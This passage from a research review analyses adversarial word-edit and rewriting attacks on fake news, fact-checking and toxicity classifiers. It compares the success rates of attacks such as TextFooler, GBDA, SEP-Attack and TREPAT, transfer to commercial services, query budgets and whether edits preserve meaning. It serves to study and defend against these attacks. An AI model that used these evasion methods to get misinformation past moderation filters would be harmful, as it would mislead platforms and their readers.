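| TextGrad | 93.5% | 266 | 74.5% | 303 |

Relaxation succeeds more often than a single linear ranking, but it takes longer. TextGrad took 3.7 seconds per SST-2 review and GBDA took 11.4, while TextFooler, which uses no gradient, took 1.0. HotFlip needs only a handful of passes per replacement, so it should be faster than the other two gradient methods, though *TextGrad* gives no time for it. Gradients are not essential for a high success rate. An attack by Lee and colleagues that only queries the classifier succeeded on 74.7% of AG News items, with a low perplexity of 147.

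GBDA's 70% on AG News is well below the 97% implied by Guo and colleagues' figures and the 87% implied by Gaiński and Bałazy's test of the same attack. The three tests used different texts and possibly different fine-tuned models, but the attack settings probably matter more. For AG News, Hou and colleagues set the weight on similarity to 200, the top of the range that Guo and colleagues searched, because lower values gave poor texts.

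An edit with low perplexity can still change a text's meaning. Hou and colleagues asked four people to label the sentiment of 100 SST-2 reviews edited by TextGrad, and on average they gave the original label to only 43.5% of them. The figure was 39.75% for BAE, a query-based attack that also produces fairly fluent text. Since there are only two labels, people chose the classifier's new label more than half the time, either because they agreed with it or because they were unsure and guessed. The sample contained only reviews that both attacks had managed to flip, and SST-2 reviews are short, so an edit can easily remove the one word that expresses the opinion. Even so, a success rate of 94% greatly overstates how often TextGrad exposes a real mistake on this task.

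### When the attacker cannot see the gradient

An attacker without the target's weights can compute gradients on a substitute model and hope the resulting text also works on the target. How well the attack transfers depends heavily on how many texts the attacker may submit.

*TextGrad* tests the hardest case, a single text. Hou and colleagues made edits to attack BERT, RoBERTa or ALBERT, then tried them on the other two models. The success rate fell from 94–96% on the original model to 50–65% on another. The success rate of TextFooler's edits fell further, to 21–38%.

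GBDA produces word probabilities rather than a single text, so it can keep generating new variants. Guo and colleagues optimised these probabilities on GPT-2, then submitted up to 1,000 samples per text to BERT until one changed the predicted label. They needed only the label from BERT, not a score.

| Texts | BERT before attack | Attack with BERT's gradients | Attack with GPT-2's gradients | Average submissions to BERT |
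|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 95.1% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 107 |
| Yelp reviews | 97.3% | 4.7% | 2.6% | 43 |
| IMDB reviews | 93.0% | 3.0% | 8.5% | 116 |

On Yelp the transferred attack did better than the direct one, probably because it could draw ten times as many samples. Its edits were also less faithful to the original text. On AG News, the sentence-embedding similarity between old and new items was 0.82 for the direct attack and 0.69 for the transferred one. Guo and colleagues found the same trade-off when they varied the similarity weight, as lowering it produced bolder edits that transferred better. RoBERTa was somewhat harder to fool than BERT, keeping 10.7% accuracy on AG News and 17.4% on IMDB.

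A platform would easily notice a hundred near-identical posts from one account. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) allows only ten submissions and uses no gradients. It instead combines the scores of four substitute models, partly because the models split text into different tokens, so gradients with respect to one model's tokens don't carry over to another's. To attack BERT, it used ALBERT, RoBERTa, a recurrent network and a convolutional network as substitutes.

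SEP-Attack weights the four models in several ways and searches for synonym replacements that lower the combined margin under each weighting. For each of the many candidate texts this produces, it swaps some of the edited words for other synonyms and checks whether the combined margin stays low. A text that works only with one exact wording probably relies on a quirk of the substitute models, so the attack submits the ten candidates whose variants also do well.

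With those ten submissions, SEP-Attack changed BERT's prediction on 59% of AG News items, 93% of Yelp reviews and 99% of IMDB reviews. Two older transfer attacks reached 13% and 22% on AG News, and 37% and 26% on IMDB. The longer texts were much easier to attack, perhaps because they offer more words to replace. If so, classifiers that read whole articles would be more vulnerable. On 100 Yelp reviews, SEP-Attack also succeeded against the commercial sentiment services of Google (75%) and Alibaba (64%).

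These tests cover topic and sentiment classification. Liu, Xu and colleagues measure how often their attack changes the classifier's verdict, not whether readers still interpret the text the same way. The attack could transfer more easily than in these tests if the filter and the substitute share a base model.

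## How well do word edits mislead fake news classifiers, and do the edited texts still make the same claim?

Deleting "only" from the false claim "David Bowie only sold records in Jamaica" leaves a claim that is almost certainly true. A fact-checking model that changes its verdict from "fake" to "real" after this edit is correct. But published success rates usually count every changed verdict as a success, so they include edits like this one along with edits that fool the classifier.

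### A gradient-guided attack on fact-checking

Afriat's bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Are BERT-based fact-checking models robust against adversarial attack?* (2023), is one of the few tests of gradient-guided word edits in this field. It applies HotFlip, which uses the gradient to rank replacement tokens, to ExPred, a fact-checking system made up of two BERT-based networks. The first takes a claim and some evidence and masks every evidence token it classifies as irrelevant. The second predicts whether the remaining evidence supports or refutes the claim.

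The attack edited the evidence but not the claim, replacing one token at a time until the verdict changed. It could replace at most 20 tokens and had to leave more than half of the evidence unchanged. On 1,000 examples from FEVER, a collection of claims paired with Wikipedia passages, it succeeded about 30% of the time. The success rate was about the same when Afriat held the first network's original mask fixed, so the masking step doesn't seem to have affected how vulnerable the system was.

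Afriat concludes that HotFlip is ineffective against ExPred, but the result is weak evidence that ExPred is robust. The attack changed more verdicts when it tried more candidates for each swap and searched over combinations of swaps. Afriat dropped that version because it took too long to run, but also doubted that it would have raised the success rate dramatically. In BODEGA, whose fact-checking task also uses FEVER, an attack that doesn't use gradients changed 77% of a BERT classifier's verdicts. That attack could also edit the claim, which may have made the verdicts easier to change.

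The 30% may also overstate how often ExPred made a real error. The attack's most common replacement was "archived", at 6% of all replacements, and others included "isbn", "buenos", "lanka" and "shouldn". Such words can easily turn the evidence into nonsense, and Afriat did not check whether the edited evidence still supported or refuted the claim. If the relevant fact is gone, neither verdict is right, but ExPred must still output one because its training data left out the FEVER examples labelled "not enough information".

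### Edits guided by the classifier's scores

An attacker who can't compute gradients can submit edited texts and see how the classifier's score changes. TextFooler, from Jin, Jin and colleagues' *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), works this way. It first deletes each word in turn to find out which ones the prediction depends on most. It then replaces words in that order, trying near-synonyms that have the same part of speech and keep the text similar enough to the original, and stops as soon as the predicted label changes.

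Much of TextFooler's effect comes from how it ranks words for replacement. On AG News, it cut BERT's accuracy from 94.2% to 12.5%. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but picked them at random, its accuracy fell only to 80.8%.

They also attacked classifiers trained on news articles from a fake news competition on the data science platform Kaggle. The articles averaged 885 words.

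| Classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| Recurrent network | 94.0% | 16.4% | 10.1% | 3,343 |
| Convolutional network | 96.7% | 15.9% | 11.0% | 3,367 |

For BERT, this is a success rate of about 80%. But the attack edited 11.7% of the words, or about 100 words in an average article. Because BERT takes in at most 512 tokens, the edits were probably denser than that in the part it processed. The attack is also conspicuous, since ranking the words alone takes nearly 900 queries for an average article.

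BERT was still more accurate on fake news than on news topics and reviews, where the same attack left it with 7% to 14% accuracy. Jin and colleagues found it easy to get a real article labelled "fake" and much harder to get a fake one labelled "real". They give no separate figures for the two, but we can work out how large the difference could be. Suppose half of the test articles were fake, and the only articles BERT still classified correctly after the attack were fake ones. TextFooler would then have changed every correct "real" verdict, but it would also have got BERT to label about 60% of the fake articles "real".

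### Why false statements were easier to disguise than fake articles

Koenders, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *How Vulnerable Are Automatic Fake News Detection Methods to Adversarial Attacks?*, tested only whether attacks could get false news classified as real. They used about 40 false statements to test nine attacks against three classifiers, two of them transformers. The average success rate was 65%.

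This average includes some weak attacks. One that mainly swaps names, numbers and places succeeded on only 3% to 21% of the statements the classifiers had got right, and one that imitates typing mistakes succeeded on 25% to 38%. TextFooler, by contrast, changed all 34 correct verdicts of BERTweet, a relative of RoBERTa trained on tweets, and 37 of RoBERTa's 39. These figures come from the paper's results for each classifier, because its table of averages differs from them for four of the nine attacks.

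TextFooler succeeded more often on false statements alone than it had on real and fake articles together, even though Jin and colleagues found it harder to flip verdicts from fake to real than the reverse. Text length is a likely reason. Replacing one word changes a large part of a short statement, but in an article the remaining text may still support the original verdict. RoBERTa's margins were also probably smaller, since its F-score was only 0.83 on the statements, while BERT classified 97.8% of the Kaggle articles correctly. With only about 40 statements, each one shifts the success rate by more than two percentage points.

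The third classifier in the comparison, Flair, appeared more robust, with attacks succeeding 55% of the time on average. Koenders and colleagues attribute this to the way Flair uses context, but transformers use context too. A better explanation seems to be that Flair also builds its word vectors from sequences of characters, so a misspelt word doesn't break into unfamiliar tokens. This would explain why Flair's advantage was greatest against misspellings. DeepWordBug, which changes single characters, succeeded 33% of the time against Flair and about 90% of the time against the two transformers. TextFooler succeeded 92% of the time against Flair, which was hardly any safer than the transformers against this attack.

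Koenders and colleagues did not have people check the edited statements, but they thought readers would still recognise many as false. One became "TrOmp hsut down American airportA on 4 Jul 201B", which few readers would take for a serious report. Another was about the death of "Hollywood Action Star Christelle Chan", so if the original hoax was about Jackie Chan, the edited version no longer makes the same claim.

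BODEGA allows a cleaner test of direction because it runs the same attack on the same classifier with and without the credible texts. The figures below are for BERT attacked with BERT-ATTACK, which uses a second copy of BERT to suggest words that fit the context. The last column covers only non-credible texts that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack.

| Task | Verdicts changed, all texts | Verdicts changed, non-credible texts only |
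|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 96% | 95% |
| Propaganda | 70% | 79% |
| Fact-checking | 77% | 62% |
| Rumours | 44% | 69% |

In fact-checking, as in the Kaggle articles, false claims were harder to disguise than the other texts. The edits changed the verdict on 62% of the recognised false claims and 77% of all texts, which implies a rate of roughly 90% for the remaining texts. TextFooler changed 70% of all verdicts on this task, but only 49% of those on false claims. On propaganda and rumours, however, the non-credible texts were easier to disguise. Only about 30% of the texts in those two tasks are non-credible, so a classifier that is unsure may lean towards "credible". Together, these results don't support a general rule that fake-to-real attacks are harder.

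### How experimenters measure similarity

TextFooler uses a sentence encoder, a network that turns a whole text into one vector, and rejects a replacement if the cosine similarity between the new and original texts' vectors is too low. Removing this check lowered BERT's accuracy on attacked film reviews only slightly, from 13.6% to 11.2%, but let in much worse replacements. In a review that calls some animated faces "very expressive", the attack replaced "expressive" with "affective" when the check was on and with "diction" when it was off.

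Jin and colleagues note that the encoder is less sensitive to changes in meaning when a text has fewer than about 20 tokens. Many headlines and single claims are that short.

In BODEGA, Przybyła and colleagues avoid setting a threshold. They give each edited text a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{BODEGA score} = \text{confusion} \times \text{semantic similarity} \times \text{character similarity}$$

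Confusion is 1 if the verdict changed and 0 if it didn't. Semantic similarity comes from BLEURT, a neural network that compares the meaning of two sentences. Character similarity is 1 minus the ratio of single-character edits between the two texts to the length of the longer text. The benchmark averages the scores over all attacked texts.

Because the BODEGA score is a product, an attack that changes most of the text ranks low even if it often fools the classifier. One attack in the benchmark paraphrases whole sentences, and it changed BERT's classification of 92% of the news articles. The paraphrased versions of those articles kept almost nothing of the originals, with an average similarity of 0.08 for meaning and 0.02 for characters, and the attack's BODEGA score was 0.00.

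Character similarity doesn't distinguish synonyms from contradictions. In the 67-character headline about radioactive dust, replacing "approaching" with "coming" takes seven single-character edits, for a similarity of 0.90. Inserting "not" before "approaching" reverses the claim but takes only four edits, counting the space, for a higher similarity of 0.94.

BLEURT is supposed to catch such cases because its training data includes pairs of contradictory sentences. But Przybyła and colleagues compared it with two other measures and found no decisive evidence that any of them was better. In one of their examples, an edit changed the year in the claim "Hannah and Her Sisters is an American 1986 film" to 1987, while the evidence still gave it as 1986. This edit was among the 20 highest-scoring in fact-checking, even though it turned a supported claim into a refuted one. If the classifier had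 labelled the original correctly, its new verdict was therefore also correct.

Averaging the similarity scores makes this worse. In fact-checking, the benchmark scores the claim and the evidence separately and averages them. If BLEURT gives an edited claim 0.6 and the untouched evidence 1, the semantic similarity is 0.8. In an article of 30 sentences, one altered sentence with a similarity of 0.4 would still leave an average of 0.98. A single false figure in a long article therefore barely lowers the attacker's score.

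### Larger models

BODEGA also includes Gemma, an openly available language model from Google, in versions with 2 and 7 billion parameters. Przybyła and colleagues write that attacks on Gemma were up to 27% more successful than those on BERT. The table shows how BERT-ATTACK performed on non-credible texts that the classifiers had recognised as such.

| Task | BERT, verdicts changed | BERT, BODEGA score | Gemma 7B, verdicts changed | Gemma 7B, BODEGA score |
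|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 95% | 0.57 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Propaganda | 79% | 0.50 | 78% | 0.53 |
| Fact-checking | 62% | 0.41 | 80% | 0.52 |
| Rumours | 69% | 0.30 | 100% | 0.44 |

The 27% is the increase in the best BODEGA score on fact-checking, from 0.41 to 0.52, not in the number of texts that fooled the classifier. The increase doesn't hold for every task. On news articles, Gemma 7B was much harder to fool than BERT, and the attack needed about 2,300 queries per article, compared with about 750 for BERT. On propaganda, the two models did about equally badly.

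Misspellings misled Gemma far less often than BERT. When DeepWordBug was run on all the fact-checking texts, it changed 53% of BERT's predictions but only 6% of Gemma 7B's. On propaganda, it changed 36% and 12%. A platform that replaced BERT with Gemma would probably no longer be fooled by many crude character edits, but it could become easier to fool with word replacements on claims and rumours.

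These results don't isolate the effect of model size, because Gemma and BERT also differ in design, original training data and fine-tuning method. Przybyła and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma with a method that needs fewer computing resources, training a small number of additional weights at reduced numerical precision. The paper leaves the cause of Gemma's weaknesses open.

### Fifty submissions

BODEGA records the number of queries but sets no limit on them. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, allowed only 50 versions of each text, based on estimates that platforms let users post between 10 and 100 times a day.

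The TREPAT attack has a language model rephrase parts of the text. The full version breaks the rephrasings into individual changes and combines these until the classifier's prediction changes. A simpler version submits the rephrasings to the classifier whole. The table shows the share of BERT's predictions that each attack changed, next to the figures for BERT-ATTACK without a limit.

| Task | Average length | BERT-ATTACK, no limit | BERT-ATTACK, 50 queries | TREPAT, full | TREPAT, simple |
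|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 words | 70% | 35% | 39% | 56% |
| Fact-checking | 41 words | 77% | 31% | 44% | 64% |
| Rumours | 320 words | 44% | 5% | 14% | 17% |
| Hyperpartisan news | 709 words | 96% | 0% | 19% | 30% |

News articles were the easiest texts to attack with unlimited queries to the classifier, but among the hardest when queries were limited. BERT-ATTACK first tests how much each word affects the verdict, so on an article it uses up its 50 queries before replacing any words. A variant that skipped this step and chose words at random changed 11% of the verdicts on articles. TREPAT did better because one rephrasing can change several parts of a sentence at once.

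The simple version changed more verdicts than the full one, but it also rewrote more of the text. On propaganda, its successful edits had an average semantic similarity of 0.54, compared with 0.71 for the full version. The difference was smaller on articles, at 0.90 and 0.94, though averaging over sentences inflates both scores.

The attacker in these tests still has one large advantage over an ordinary user. It receives a numerical score after every submission, while a user whose post is removed learns only that it was rejected. Przybyła and colleagues kept the score partly so that platforms could use the method to test their own filters but outsiders could not exploit it. When the attacker was allowed more queries, at 250 per text, methods designed for long searches began to outperform TREPAT.

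The same tests confirmed that larger models are not always safer. Przybyła and colleagues also found that the language models used for the attack often replaced crude or offensive wording with euphemisms that no longer fitted the text. The attack had to filter most of these out.

### What people found when they read the edited texts

Jin and colleagues had two people judge TextFooler's edits, but only for film reviews and for SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs. They used 100 edited texts from each. The judges gave the edited text the same label as the original for 92% of the reviews and 85% of the sentence pairs.

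The lower figure is probably the better guide to fact-checking, which also depends on whether one text follows from another. Jin and colleagues point out that "a kid is running" follows from "a kid with red hat is running", but that "a girl is running", which uses a near-synonym, does not. Replacing "kid" with "girl" in a film review would usually leave its label unchanged.

For BODEGA, Przybyła and colleagues read the 20 edits with the highest scores in each task, all of them from BERT-ATTACK against a recurrent network. They judged that 66 of the 80 preserved the original meaning well enough, or 82.5%. The failures were concentrated in two tasks:

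| Task | Edits that changed the meaning too much, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 1 |
| Propaganda | 0 |
| Fact-checking | 5 |
| Rumours | 8 |

Some of the successful edits show a clear weakness in the classifier. One fact-checking verdict changed when the attack replaced a comma in the evidence with a question mark. In the propaganda task, replacing "homes" with "houses" in a sentence about hurricane damage in Puerto Rico changed the verdict, although the facts stayed the same.

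The 82.5% is probably too favourable for edits in general, because it covers only the highest-scoring edits from a strong attack on the weakest classifier. Even so, excluding edits that change the meaning too much would lower some success rates noticeably. BERT-ATTACK got 62% of recognised false claims past BERT. If a quarter of those edits changed the meaning too much, as in the sample of 20, the real success rate would be about 47%.

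The near-perfect result for news articles depends on what counts as keeping the meaning. In 13 of the 20 articles, the edit changed some detail in a sentence or two, and Przybyła and colleagues counted these as successes because the rest of the article carried the original message. One of these edits changed a report that the Syrian army had retaken east Aleppo into a report about south Aleppo. That change matters little to an attacker who wants to get a partisan article published, but it matters a great deal to one who wants to spread a specific claim about east Aleppo.

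A 2024 competition produced a larger set of human judgements. Six teams attacked three classifiers on the four BODEGA tasks and on tweets about COVID-19 (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*). Two people read each of 600 successful fact-checking edits, and a third settled disagreements. The readers' instructions were to treat a changed name, year or place as a change of meaning, so they would have rejected the edit that changed 1986 to 1987.

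The human judgements differed from the automatic ranking. One team replaced letters with lookalike characters, such as the digit 1 for the letter l. It came last by BODEGA score but did well with the human readers, who could still read the original claim. According to the later paper on TREPAT, the competition's human evaluation showed that word replacements often changed the meaning of the whole phrase.

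Two linguists compared TREPAT's edits with those of the strongest competing attack for each classifier and task, using 350 texts. Where they had a preference, they judged TREPAT's version closer in meaning to the original for 64% of the propaganda sentences, 66% of the fact-checking texts, 69% of the rumours and 75% of the articles. When both linguists judged the same text and made a clear choice, they agreed 75% of the time.

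A preference for one edit over another doesn't show that either preserved the claim. In one propaganda sentence, BERT-ATTACK had replaced the newspaper name "Guardian" with "forward", and the linguists could easily prefer another edit to that one. They could also answer that neither edit kept the meaning, but the published percentages exclude those answers. On style, the linguists found the competing edit more natural than TREPAT's in 60% of fact-checking cases. TREPAT's rephrasings sometimes repeated words or information, as in "their sincerely-held belief beliefs".

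### Rewriting the tone of an article

Newer language models can rewrite a whole article rather than swap a few words. Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026), in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, had a model rewrite news articles in a positive, negative or neutral tone without changing the facts. They tested the rewritten articles on a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a detector trained to ignore a publisher's writing style, and two general language models with no special training for the task.

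Changing the articles' tone considerably reduced the detectors' performance. They tended to classify neutral articles as real and emotional ones as fake, so a neutral rewrite should give a fake article the best chance of being classified as real. This tendency could also harm honest publishers, since a true story written in an emotional tone is more likely to be labelled fake. One of the three test collections has only 90 articles, so small differences there mean little.

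A rewrite like this would score low on character similarity because it can change most of the words. It may still preserve the claim better than replacing a single word would, as long as the model doesn't change names, numbers or events. Tahmasebi and colleagues checked by hand whether the rewrites preserved the facts. They cite the time this took as one reason they ran the experiments with rewritten articles only once.

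An edit can change a text's correct label without changing its facts. One of the collections labels satire, hoaxes and propaganda all as "fake". A hoax rewritten in a neutral tone is still a hoax, but a propaganda article rewritten that way may lose much of what made it propaganda. The same problem arises in BODEGA's propaganda task, where the label depends on whether a sentence uses a technique such as flag-waving. If an edit removes the flag-waving, the correct label becomes "no propaganda", even though the facts are unchanged.

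## Why does a small change in a few tokens move a fake news verdict?

Replacing "homes" with "houses" changed one propaganda verdict in BODEGA. There are three common explanations for this sensitivity. The input may contain so many numbers that tiny changes to them add up. The classifier may rely on surface features that a small edit can disturb. Or a few components inside the network may pass on most of an attack's effect.

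### Many tiny changes

A text of 512 tokens with 768 numbers each gives an attacker 393,216 numbers to adjust. FGSM's estimated effect is ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, so the advantage of having more numbers to adjust depends on how much they increase that sum.

Goodfellow and colleagues predicted that the effect would grow in proportion to the number of inputs. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, corrected this. Developers normally start training with smaller weights when a neuron has more inputs. For a single neuron with $d$ inputs, a typical weight has a size of about $1/\sqrt d$, which gives

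$$\sum_{j=1}^{d}|g_j| \approx d\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt d}=\sqrt d$$

The square root is 92 for the headline's 8,448 numbers and 627 for the full 512 tokens. Shifting every number by 0.005 in the harmful direction would therefore change the neuron's output by about 0.46 for the headline and 3.1 for the longer text. Random shifts of the same size would typically change it by about 0.005 in both cases.

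Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the square-root rule for a wide class of feedforward networks before training. In their image experiments it also held after training, but it weakened and eventually disappeared as they penalised steep gradients more heavily. They did not test transformers, and the rule may not carry over to longer texts. The toy classifier averages its tokens with weights that add up to 1, so its absolute slopes add up to 3 however many tokens there are. A transformer's attention also takes weighted averages, so the 768 numbers per token may matter more than the 512 tokens.

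The argument also depends on the kind of budget. Under a joint L2 budget ε, the neuron's output changes by at most ε times the Euclidean norm of its weights. That norm stays at about 1 for any number of inputs, so a longer text is no easier to attack.

Edits to a few words fit this explanation less well. Replacing a token changes all 768 numbers of its embedding, but the attacker can't choose them separately. The changes are not tiny, and most don't line up with the gradient. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) measured how much this restriction limits an attacker. To dictate one token of a small language model's output, an attacker had to replace about eight input tokens. An attacker who could set the model's internal numbers directly needed to control only about 1/24 of the numbers for a single token.

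Relative to the amount of information the attacker controlled, the two attacks differed in strength by no more than a factor of two, which supports the dimension explanation. But Fort measured how much output an attacker can control, not how small a change to the input can work. An attacker also has far less to control in a two-label verdict than in a choice among 50,000 tokens, so the limited choice of words may protect a classifier less than these figures suggest.

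### Which words carry the verdict

Flores and Hao (2022), in *An Adversarial Benchmark for Fake News Detection Models*, looked for surface cues in BERT classifiers. They trained one on news articles from a 2017 Kaggle competition and others on LIAR, a collection of short political statements with fact-checkers' ratings. To see which words the article classifier relied on, they computed gradient-times-input scores. These multiply each number in a token's embedding by the slope of the "fake" score at that number, then add up the products:

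$$s_i = g_i\cdot x_i$$

In the toy classifier with fixed weights, this method gives each token's exact contribution, such as 1.54 for "secretly". In the version with attention, it gives "secretly" a score of 2.49, but setting the token's embedding to zero would lower the "fake" score by only 1.56. Like HotFlip's estimate, the method can be inaccurate over long distances in embedding space.

The words with the most extreme scores in the article classifier included names that appeared only once or twice in the data, such as "Sanford" and "Jody". "Trump", "Hillary" and "Obama" had average scores near zero. Flores and Hao suggest that common names appear in many different publications, so the classifier can't tie them to one political leaning. But averaging alone could produce this pattern. If the scores were random noise, the average for a name with hundreds of occurrences would be near zero,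 while a name that occurs once would keep its single score, however extreme.

Their tests with edited texts are more informative:

| Edit | Expected verdict | Kaggle articles, verdicts changed | LIAR statements, verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negate the sentences | Reversed | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| In true statements, swap politicians for members of the other party | "Fake" | 4.0% | 20.0% |
| In fake statements, delete adverbs such as "totally" | Unchanged | 0.9% | 0.0% |

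The article classifier almost never responded to negation. This may be partly because the script only looks for sentences with a third-person singular subject and adds or removes "not" after verbs such as "is" and "should", which could leave much of a long article unchanged. Flores and Hao also concede that their models may not respond to edits of this kind, in which case passing the adverb test is weak evidence of robustness.

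They attribute the higher figures on LIAR to its more factual statements. That seems doubtful, because their two-class LIAR model was only 57.5% accurate. Answering "real" every time would score about 56% on LIAR's test set with the same division of the labels. A model that close to guessing probably has small margins, so almost any edit could change its verdict.

### Text length as a cue

Pal and Tople (2020), in *To Transfer or Not to Transfer*, found that a fake news classifier had apparently learned to treat short articles as fake, a cue that doesn't depend on particular words. In their training data, 72% of real articles but only 45% of fake ones reached BERT's limit of 512 tokens. They fine-tuned BERT on this data, then removed sentences from 100 real and 100 fake articles. Accuracy on the real articles fell from about 90% to 12%, while accuracy on the fake ones rose to 100%.

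Pal and Tople also added sentences from a real article to short fake ones, which cut BERT's accuracy on the fake articles from 100% to 61%. They attribute the drop to the added sentences moving BERT's vector for the text closer to the real article's. But the sentences also made the fake articles longer, so the length cue may account for part of the effect. Adding sentences of the same length from another fake article would have separated the two explanations.

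They also tested a recurrent network. Adding up one score per word, regardless of word order, was enough to classify 97.4% of 4,000 articles correctly. "Obama" counted towards "real" and "Wikileaks" towards "fake". BERT resisted the attack based on these word scores, so it was doing more than adding up words, but article length could still mislead it.

### What near-perfect accuracy suggests about the data

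Flores and Hao's article classifier was 98.8% accurate on unedited texts, which is suspiciously high for a task that should often require outside knowledge. This accuracy suggests that real and fake articles in the Kaggle data differ in ways that are easy to detect and unrelated to whether their claims are true.

The best evidence for this comes from a different Kaggle collection, examined in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026). Its real articles all come from Reuters, and its fake articles come from other outlets. The word "Reuters" appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Verma removed the name, the topic labels and the duplicate articles, but the F-score of a simple word-based classifier fell only from 0.994 to 0.981. Without the 1,000 most informative words, it was still 0.926. The remaining cues included "said" and the names of weekdays for real news,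 and "video" and "featured image" for fake news.

DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, reached an F-score of 0.999 on a random test split. When Verma tested it on topics missing from its training data, it labelled almost everything "fake", and its F-score dropped to 0.26. Part of that drop came from a badly placed threshold and a much smaller share of fake articles in the test data, but its ranking of the articles also got worse, more than the simple classifier's did. On LIAR, it was less accurate than always answering "real" would have been, though LIAR's statements are also much shorter than its training articles. This is one researcher's audit of one collection, and it doesn't establish which cues the competition data contain.

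The audit also makes it harder to explain why small edits work. If the cues are spread over a whole article, changing a few words should remove only a small part of them. TextFooler changed about 100 words in an average Kaggle article, so it could have succeeded there even if the classifier didn't depend on just a few words. A single replacement is more likely to matter in a short claim, or in an article already close to the decision boundary.

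Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, tested surface cues more directly. They had a language model rewrite texts so that simple or complex wording went with a particular label in training, then reversed the pairing in the test data. A BERT-based classifier's average accuracy across 16 collections fell from 78.1% to 7.0%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the classifier was following the wording and ignoring almost everything else. This shows that it will use a strong cue if the training data contain one, but not how much classifiers rely on such cues in ordinary data.

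Wan and colleagues also reversed cues that were already present, such as sentiment and topic. On Pheme, a collection of rumours, reversing sentiment cut the accuracy of DeBERTa, another relative of BERT, from 89.7% to 31.0%. On two Kaggle collections, reversing sentiment, style, topic or the predictability of the wording lowered its accuracy by at most about four percentage points. DeBERTa must have used other cues there, and Verma's results suggest that these could have been traces of the publisher.

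### Too sensitive to wording, too insensitive to meaning

Jin and colleagues used TextFooler to change about 80% of BERT's correct verdicts. Flores and Hao's negation script changed 0.3% on what appears to be the same Kaggle data. The comparison is uneven because TextFooler tries thousands of versions of an article and the negation script tries one. Still, both results are consistent with a classifier that responds more to wording than to what the text claims.

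In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) measured both kinds of error in the same BERT model, trained on MNLI's sentence pairs. Replacing words with synonyms wrongly changed the model's answer in 36.6% of cases. In a second attack, they replaced one word with an antonym to change the correct answer, but the model kept its old answer in 57.5% of cases. For example, it was 99.5% confident that a sentence about employers still driving implied that an "employee" had continued to drive.

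An antonym doesn't always change the correct answer, so the second figure may be somewhat too high. But training the model to ignore synonym replacements reduced the first kind of error to 10.6% and raised the second to 63.3%. Making a fake news filter more stable under word edits could therefore make it more likely to miss an edit that turns a true claim into a false one.

### A few attention heads

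Each of BERT's 12 layers has 12 attention heads, which compute separate attention weights and combine their results. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) looked for the heads that make toxicity classifiers vulnerable, but they did not study fake news. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on Jigsaw, which contains comments written by people, and ToxiGen, which contains machine-generated statements about minority groups.

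They first zeroed the output of one head at a time and measured the loss on unedited texts. If the loss rose, the head was helping the classifier. They then attacked the classifiers by perturbing embeddings and replacing the perturbed embeddings with actual tokens, and repeated the test on the texts that had fooled the classifiers. They called a head "vulnerable" if zeroing it lowered the loss on those texts.

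| Model and data | Most vulnerable head | Accuracy regained by silencing it | Accuracy regained by silencing five heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | Layer 9, head 5 | 50.5 points | 84.9 points |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | Layer 6, head 1 | 70.4 points | 76.7 points |
| BERT, ToxiGen | Layer 9, head 5 | 23.6 points | 34.1 points |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | Layer 6, head 1 | 23.5 points | 38.9 points |

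The starting accuracy was close to zero because the test included only successful attacks. When Furniturewala and Zubiaga chose the heads using half of the attacked texts and tested them on the other half, the gains from silencing the top head differed by less than one percentage point.

On Jigsaw, however, these gains mostly reflect a shift towards "non-toxic", because the silenced heads also helped the classifiers recognise toxic comments. The shift corrects harmless comments that an attack had made look toxic, and the gains were large because only 7.9% of the comments in the original attack set were toxic. When 10% of the attacked comments were toxic, silencing RoBERTa's two most vulnerable heads regained 87.1 points, but when 90% were toxic it regained 9.9. The trend reaches about zero for a set of only toxic comments. On unedited texts, silencing the two heads lost 0.6 points at the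 natural share of toxic comments and 36.9 points when 90% were toxic.

A fake news filter with a similar structure would have the same problem. Silencing the head could clear real articles that an attack had made look fake, but it would catch hardly any fake ones altered to look real. The ToxiGen results are more encouraging, because silencing two heads still regained 15.5 points for BERT and 38.4 points for RoBERTa when 90% of the attacked texts were toxic.

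### Telling the explanations apart

The three explanations can all be true. A surface cue can make the verdict depend on certain words, one attention head can pass on most of that dependence, and the many numbers in each embedding can let an attacker exploit it with a tiny perturbation. But the number of dimensions can't fully explain the vulnerability, because BERT and RoBERTa both use 768 numbers per token, yet the same attack succeeded on 67.9% of Jigsaw comments against BERT and only 32.6% against RoBERTa. Some of that gap may exist because the attack uses BERT to propose replacement words.

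An experiment on fake news could start with Wan and colleagues' rewriting method. A researcher would train two copies of BERT on the same articles. In the "cued" version, fake articles use complex words and real ones use simple words. In the "balanced" version, wording is unrelated to the label. The explanations predict different results:

| Measurement | Mainly dimension | Mainly surface cues | Mainly a few heads |
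|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest embedding perturbation that changes the verdict | Similar in both copies | Larger in the balanced copy | Similar in both copies |
| Perturbing only cue words, compared with equally many other words | Little difference | Much smaller perturbation needed on cue words | No clear prediction |
| Silencing heads chosen on other attacked texts | Little help | Helps mainly in the cued copy | Helps in both copies |

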